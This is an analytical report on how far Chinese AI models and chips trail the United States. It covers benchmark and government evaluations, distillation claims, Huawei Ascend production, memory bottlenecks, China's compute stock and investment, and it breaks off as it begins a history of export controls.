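China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, estimated the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. If Bloomberg used the same method each time, the decline is good evidence that Chinese models were catching up. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it depends on how hard the tests are. In July, K3 trailed the leader on Artificial Analysis's index by 5%. On the harder index it trailed Fable 5.1 by 17%, though this was partly because Fable 5.1 was newer.

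The gap can be very large on a hard test. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives AI agents tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a pass rate of 10.8%. The best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6% of the time, and K3 never passed. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Bloomberg's figures put within 3% of the frontier, passed 1.2% of the time, about a ninth as often as Claude. American models also varied a lot, with GPT-6 Astra passing only 4.8% of the time.

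China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China was two to three years behind the United States before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. The American government estimates a much longer gap.

### The American government's test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests Chinese models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. If one pupil sits a hard paper and another an easy one, their raw marks aren't comparable, so examiners estimate the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treated models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions:

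p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given rise in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled ability so that a 200-point increase triples the odds.

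V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, and GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as ten times the odds per 400 points. That gives a factor of 14 and the same 93%.)

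| If V4 Pro solves a task | GPT-5.5 should solve it about |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 58% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time |

The last row shows how an easy test can hide a large difference in ability, and the actual scores follow this pattern. V4 Pro got 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On graduate-level science questions they got 90% and 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%.

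CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's benchmarks and got the same result, so the disagreement comes mainly from which tests each side used.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

DeepSeek had an interest in publishing the benchmarks that suited it. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing the results, which would rule out picking tests because V4 Pro failed them. The list could still favour American models, because CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity, which a Chinese developer may care less about. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only part of the test. PortBench is private, which keeps its answers out of training data but also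 prevents outsiders from checking it.

A single test of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, made up one of the five fields and so carried a fifth of the weight in the eight-month estimate. V4 Pro scored 46% on it, against 79% for GPT-5.5. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the newer Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, then six months old. The scores published for GLM-5.2 don't include the puzzle test, so some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from the change in tests.

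The objection about cybersecurity is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, so including cyber tests would have shortened GLM-5.2's overall lag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a useful check because it has less at stake in the rivalry than the Commerce Department. Clark's *Import AI 465* quotes AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. The lag was longer on a long simulated attack, which requires the model to carry out many steps in order.

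In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb matched each leading open model with a closed model of equal ability on the Artificial Analysis index and found much shorter lags. Together, these sources allow a comparison of two Chinese models across several tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 months | not tested |
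| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | up to 7 months | 4.3 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several fields | 8 months | 6 months |

The lags are shortest on well-known benchmarks and longer on private tests and long tasks. One explanation is that developers tune their models to benchmarks they can see. Clark suspected this of K3, which seemed brittle to him despite its excellent scores, but as a co-founder of Anthropic he is not a neutral judge of its competitors. Moonshot's earlier model, K2 Thinking, was also uneven. In tests by CAISI (2025), it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but lost on a cybersecurity test, 40% to 74%.

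K3's best result suggests that its ability comes from more than practice on public tests. K3 came second on a test of long office projects that Artificial Analysis keeps private, with a rating of 1,547, behind Fable 5 at 1,583 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,495. By the usual formula for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 55% of comparisons with K3.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Its average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, though the two figures compare different groups. The threshold for a real change was a lag that settled below four months. Kimi's lag was well below that in July and October on Artificial Analysis's index, but CAISI's and AISI's results for other Chinese models were mostly above it. Two strong releases in four months, measured on one index, are not enough to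 establish a lasting change, but they make it hard to believe that the lag is still seven or eight months on ordinary office work.

### The joint British and American test of K3

CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 together in July, but only on cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average on the first test.

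| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the most serious level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. That is a large gap for a model that ranked third in the world on general ability. However, the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes turned off the outer safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same performance from them. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made the attack easier for every model than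 a real one would be.

Later cybersecurity tests may be less informative about Moonshot's general progress. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low score could reflect that restriction rather than weaker general ability, and it would also lower any average that includes cybersecurity.

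### Models that American companies have not released

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves. RANE pointed out in July that the rankings placing K3 near the top did not include Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies had so many unreleased models. His remark deserves some weight because Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that month, and a founder in that position would normally want to sound optimistic.

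Holding a model back distorts the lag in a simple way:

lag between the laboratories = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

The delays are the months between finishing a model and releasing it. For example, if the public lag were four months, and American companies waited three months before release while Chinese companies waited one, the laboratories would be six months apart. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag equals the lag between laboratories. Chinese start-ups that depend on popular releases to attract investors probably have less reason to wait, but their delays are no better known than American companies' delays.

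CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rare comparison with an early version of Mythos. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. (CAISI's figures for this test differ a little from those in the joint assessment.) On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80%, GPT-5.5 78% and GLM-5.2 42%. On the graduate science questions, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview. In this case the hidden lead was large in one field and small or absent in others, so adding a fixed number of months to every public estimate would be wrong.

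The public lag is the one that matters to businesses choosing a model, because they can't buy Mythos if Anthropic won't sell it. The hidden lag matters more to governments worried about cyberattacks, and to the laboratories if their private models speed up the next round of research.

### Can a follower that copies ever overtake?

ABC News reports that the American government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", meaning that they train their models on huge numbers of answers from American ones. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable and had access to Nvidia chips covered by export controls.

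The Decoder includes no reply from Moonshot. In its launch announcement, the company attributes K3's gains to the model's new architecture, data and training methods, and doesn't mention American models as a source. DeepSeek had been more direct, denying that it had deliberately added OpenAI's answers to V3's training data.

The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven scores support the charge. Anthropic blocks requests for help with serious cyberattacks, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect plenty of material on programming and office work but very little on exploiting software. A model trained on this material would score well in general but poorly on ExploitBench, as K3 does. This explanation is reasonable, but other causes could produce the same scores, including a developer's lack of interest in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 had the opposite pattern in CAISI's results, with a shorter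 lag in cyber tasks than overall.

Timing also limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index only five weeks before Moonshot released K3, and pre-training a model of that size takes weeks or months. Unless Moonshot had access to Fable much earlier, it could have used Fable's answers only in post-training. That might still have helped a lot, since R1 showed how much a model can improve in post-training. Moonshot could also have been copying older Claude models for longer.

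A model trained on another model's answers may surpass its teacher if the developer checks the answers and discards the wrong ones. Without that check, a student that learns to answer exactly as its teacher does will match the teacher's score, such as 60% on a set of problems. But if the teacher has a 60% chance on each problem and the developer asks four times, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent. The developer can then train the student on correct solutions to nearly every problem, which may make it more reliable than its teacher. The developer can also combine the best answers of several American models.

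When no teacher model can solve a problem, the follower has nothing to copy and needs its own reinforcement learning, of the kind DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier cheaply, and the developer's own training can take it further. After Moonshot added a large amount of reinforcement learning, K3.1 Pro scored higher on that index than Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the best American models of the previous month. That is true even if every accusation about K3 is correct. K3.1 Pro didn't take the lead, because Opus 5.5 scored higher.

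American companies could make copying harder by selling access to fewer people or keeping their best models private for longer. This would cost them revenue, and some of the customers they turned away would presumably go to Kimi or DeepSeek. It also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from improving a model it had already trained.

At the Beijing conference where Tang spoke in January, researchers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at under 20%, but Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the leading AI company could be Chinese by then. K3 and its successor make Yao's view more plausible. But to stay ahead, a Chinese company would have to make discoveries it couldn't copy from American models, and the experiments for that need far more computing power than copying does.

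## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's shortage of computing power

Chinese developers can buy foreign chips (legally or from smugglers), rent them in data centres abroad, or use chips made in China. The American government can restrict the foreign supply, so China's ability to keep up on its own depends largely on Huawei, the telecoms company whose Ascend series makes it the country's biggest designer of AI accelerators.

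### How an accelerator is made, and where China is behind

An accelerator has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Designers usually want large dies because they hold more arithmetic units, but Huawei has switched to smaller ones. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. According to Epoch AI, the likely reason is that China can't yet make large dies reliably.

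A factory prints a chip's design onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength prints very fine patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and gets finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more than N+3.

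The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%, while a die of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects would yield only 12%. By the same formula, the 910C's dies would yield about 18% and the 950's about 35%, so the 950's smaller dies would give Huawei roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer. Actual yields can be higher, because a manufacturer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yields as below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC.

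Specialists disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for data-centre chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found the process in a Huawei phone and called it China's most advanced so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3's yields would be too low for data-centre chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using N+3 for the 950 anyway, and the chip's smaller dies may make this possible.

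China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Potkin, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making advanced DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, although Chinese companies do much better in tools for etching wafers and depositing thin films than in lithography. The Chinese DUV machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan warned that making a few of them doesn't prove they can run reliably over thousands of wafers. For now, they are useful as a backup in case Western governments stop ASML from selling or servicing its DUV machines in China.

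DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE, another Shanghai toolmaker, gets over 90% of its key components in China. That would protect the company from foreign restrictions, but the figure doesn't measure how precise or fast SMEE's machines are.

EUV is further off. Citing Reuters, TrendForce (2025) reported that China had finished a prototype in early 2025, built partly with components from old ASML machines. It could produce EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that was three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use hundreds of watts, because a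 weak source takes too long to expose each wafer. These dates are consistent with Epoch AI's assumption that Chinese EUV will not help Huawei much before the end of the decade.

### Why memory is the present bottleneck

A logic die also needs a fast supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. A language model rereads its active weights for every token it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

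China has so far depended on foreign HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Chinese buyers had obtained about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Samsung shipped seven million of these in the month between the announcement of an American restriction in December 2024 and the date it took effect. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026.

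The main domestic supplier of HBM is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel works, of the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that with unlimited memory, China's factories could make more than five million 910Cs that year. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington to loosen its limits on HBM but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

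Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with two versions of its Ascend 950 chip. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, which requires moving a lot of data to and from memory. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts and uses slower memory that is easier to obtain. The scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

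Patel and colleagues dismissed the slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei could smuggle in more HBM. Epoch AI now estimates that production will nearly double and that half the chips will use the slower memory. Forecasts of Huawei's output up to 2030 could be wrong in the same way.

### Packaging and linking chips

The last step in making an accelerator, called packaging, is to mount the logic dies and memory on a shared base and connect them. China is fairly strong at packaging because foreign companies have long sent chips to Chinese firms for this step. Huawei wants to use this strength to make up for SMIC's weaker lithography by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports that a phone chip made this way in 2026 has 54% more transistors per unit of area than its predecessor.

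Stacking large dies is much harder than stacking small ones. Both dies in a stack must work, so if 70% of phone dies are good, about half the stacks will work, even if joining them causes no defects. With dies of 800 square millimetres and the same defect density, only 1% to 2% of stacks would work. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028 with a denser process.

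A developer then links thousands of accelerators so that they can work on one model. Huawei is probably closest to Nvidia at this step. Its CloudMatrix system puts 384 chips on one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system due at the end of 2026 connects 8,192. In a network that large, the chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

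Software has been a weakness for Ascend chips. Huawei's CANN, which developers use to program them, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. It then converted the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100, less than the older 910C at 0.76, but it can also do faster, low-precision arithmetic that the 910C can't.

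| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On these figures, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average, so the total computing power of its chips is just under 4% of Nvidia's. With the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favour Huawei, the share is still only 6%.

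Epoch AI says the smuggling figures are guesses, and the comparison covers only one company on each side, leaving out Chinese designers such as Cambricon and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former official urging the Senate to tighten export controls, cites an even lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

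Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it can produce almost 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM but nine times the computing power per gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much. More memory would help Huawei a lot, but by then its weaker logic dies would hold it back almost as much as its memory shortage. If Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

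Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 has half the computing power of a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman, also writing for Epoch AI, were more optimistic. They found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, and that the gap had been shrinking since 2018. The later report puts the gap at almost seven times and growing. Part of the difference arises because Blablová and Rahman compared speeds with 16-bit numbers, while the later figure is for 4-bit numbers, which take less work to process and which Nvidia's newest chips handle especially well. The type of arithmetic doesn't explain all of it, because the gap is still five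 times on the H100 scale, where a B300 counts as 2.5 and a 950 as 0.5.

The 950 compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the same memory speed per dollar. A company whose models mostly write long answers could therefore find Huawei's chips decent value, if it could get enough of them.

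### Inside Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. The number and type of units show how much heat a building can shed, and servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. They found four buildings with enough cooling for dense AI servers, three of which seemed to be running. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

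The Horinger site has an estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by that measure, and even the top of the range would be only about 12%. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, though they could have missed some.

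Horinger is about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024, at 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record size has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in a little over a year. At its recent rate, the record would grow more than fourfold in that time.

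### How much computing power China has in total

Huawei's yearly output is only part of the computing power Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source, apparently through around the end of 2025.

| Source | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
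| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer started instead from the computing power that Chinese models would need, and independently reached almost the same total. But rented chips, the largest item, are also the least certain. The figure for domestic chips overstates what China can make alone, since many Ascends contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or another Korean company.

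The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Without the chips rented abroad, it is about 9%, close to the 10% share that Epoch AI gives for China in another estimate. The difference between 14% and 10% therefore comes mostly from whether the chips abroad are counted.

Official Chinese figures sound much larger. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that China had 2,592 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations per second. The figure means little without the type of arithmetic, because an H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit ones. China's official total for June 2025 used 16-bit arithmetic, according to Tao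 (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. If the new figure does too, it works out as:

2,592 exaflops ÷ 0.000989 exaflops per H100 ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

According to a government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, China had a total of 1,590 exaflops of computing power at the end of 2025. That converts to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The official figure therefore looks plausible, though it may include old or idle machines. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Nvidia would produce that much computing power in about six weeks.

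All these conversions use a chip's peak speed, which favours chips built for training. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users because of its fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, so the total probably understates China's ability to serve users.

The gap looks much smaller when measured by how much power data centres can draw. China's can draw over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But China has been better at building data centres than at filling them with powerful chips. Many of them do ordinary computing, and many are partly empty.

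### Training and running models on Chinese chips

Despite DeepSeek's trouble with R2, other developers have trained large models on Chinese hardware. In December 2026 China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion weights and uses about 17 billion at a time. Chi and Xu report that the company trained it entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's software framework. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips and raised training speed by 15% to 30%. On paper, those chips equal about 6,200 H100s, roughly three times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3.

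In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Chi and Xu don't name the chip. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the cluster would have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s if it used Huawei's 910Cs, but only about 7,500 if it used Alibaba's chips. ByteDance has also completed pre-training of its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

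These runs show that Chinese chips can now train large models from start to finish, which answers some of the doubts R2 raised, but they don't show that the chips can produce a frontier model. Chi and Xu's examples don't include K3 or DeepSeek V4, and Epoch AI says Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Progress in running finished models is easier to see. On December 1, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Nvidia chips and the Ascend 950. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that the Ascend version already handles a large volume of users' requests. DeepSeek says that prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and that half of all answers began within 0.28 seconds.

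DeepSeek also says that each Ascend earns about $17.60 an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would earn back its purchase price after about seven weeks of constant use, not counting electricity, servers and staff. The figure is DeepSeek's own, and few chips are busy all the time, but it suggests that the 950 can be profitable despite its low speed. DeepSeek has published the software, so smaller companies can use it too. Each one that moves to Ascend also gives Huawei more experience with its customers' problems, the kind of feedback that helped Nvidia improve CUDA.

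Five days later, MiniMax released its M4 model, which it had adapted for Chinese chips. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. Founders have reason to praise their models on launch day, so his statement is good evidence that the shortage is real.

### Spending and investment

Everlyn and colleagues found that the combined capital spending of the Chinese internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they brought in. The total excludes ByteDance, probably the biggest spender, which is private and rents nearly all its data centres.

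A full year at that rate would come to $80 billion, which fits reasonably well with Rhodium Group's forecast of $139 billion for all Chinese companies. That forecast is about a sixth of Rhodium's figure for American companies. The Chinese government may narrow the gap a little. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) reports a state plan to invest about $295 billion in AI computing between 2026 and 2030, or about $59 billion a year, though some of this may overlap with the companies' own budgets.

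Private investors have also become more willing to invest. In October 2026 DeepSeek, which had relied on its parent hedge fund, was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, and some reports said as much as $15 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). That is about 20 times what MiniMax raised on the stock market in January, but still modest by American standards. Anthropic's spending on compute would reach around $27 billion in 2026 at its recent rate of growth.

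DeepSeek might also struggle to turn the money into computing power. At $20,000 each, $12 billion would buy 600,000 Ascends, or 40% of Huawei's expected production for 2026. No single customer is likely to get that many while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also want chips. More investment would help a Chinese developer outbid its rivals for existing chips, and over several years it could help pay for new factories. But it can't increase accelerator production much in 2027 if CXMT can't supply enough memory.

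### How far efficiency can make up for scale

Chinese developers have responded to the shortage by making their models more efficient. Yan said that MiniMax had made its M4 model 55 times more efficient in two months, partly by having it consider only about 0.2% of the available data at each step. That gain is larger than Huawei's 25-fold disadvantage against Nvidia, but it almost certainly doesn't apply to everything a developer does, since Yan still blamed a lack of compute for M4's weaknesses. Skipping most of the data saves a lot of computation on long documents but much less on short questions.

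Moonshot's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from K2 to K3 is a better basis for a calculation because it covers all the changes to the model combined. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100,000 H100-equivalents and an American one has a million.

| Situation | Chinese laboratory's effective compute | American laboratory's effective compute | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
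| Only the Chinese laboratory has it | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 times |
| Both have it | 250,000 | 2,500,000 | 10 times |

The improvement removes a large part of the disadvantage while it stays private. To overtake, the Chinese laboratory would need three improvements of this size (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 is about 16), and the American laboratory would have to miss all three. That is unlikely because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their weights and describe their methods, and others may independently discover even a secret method. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that a technique that let models run well with less memory would ease both Huawei's and Nvidia's chip shortages.

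Some improvements could still help China more than the United States, if they save something that only China lacks. Those that save memory are unlikely to, because Nvidia is also short of it and has considered putting less in its next flagship chip. China is also at a disadvantage because the leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so they can adopt Moonshot's ideas more easily than Moonshot can adopt theirs.

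Greater efficiency lets a follower match the leader's earlier models. If methods available to everyone cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter each year, the rate Amodei gave, and the Chinese laboratory's compute also grows 2.5 times a year, its effective compute rises tenfold a year. It would match the American laboratory's present model in about a year, but the American laboratory would have a better model by then.

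Most lags measured in 2026 were shorter than that, between two and eight months. Distillation and the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle probably explain part of the difference. American laboratories also use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in training compute may be less than tenfold. If Washington managed to block both distillation and access to foreign chips, the lag would probably grow.

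## Export controls on chips and rare earths, 2022 to 2026

The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration tightened the rules several times, and the Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2025, then tightened them again in November 2026. China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets, and it restricted their export in 2025. The United States lifted some of its controls soon afterwards, which makes this episode the clearest test of whether China's strength in another industry can change American AI policy.

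### The American rules up to early 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its rule of October 7, 2022 barred Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark". The rule applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because the American government claims authority over foreign goods whose makers rely on American technology.

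The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS gave too much weight to the speed of data exchange and underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips.

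A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the 2022 rule's limits. BIS dropped the test of link speed and now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

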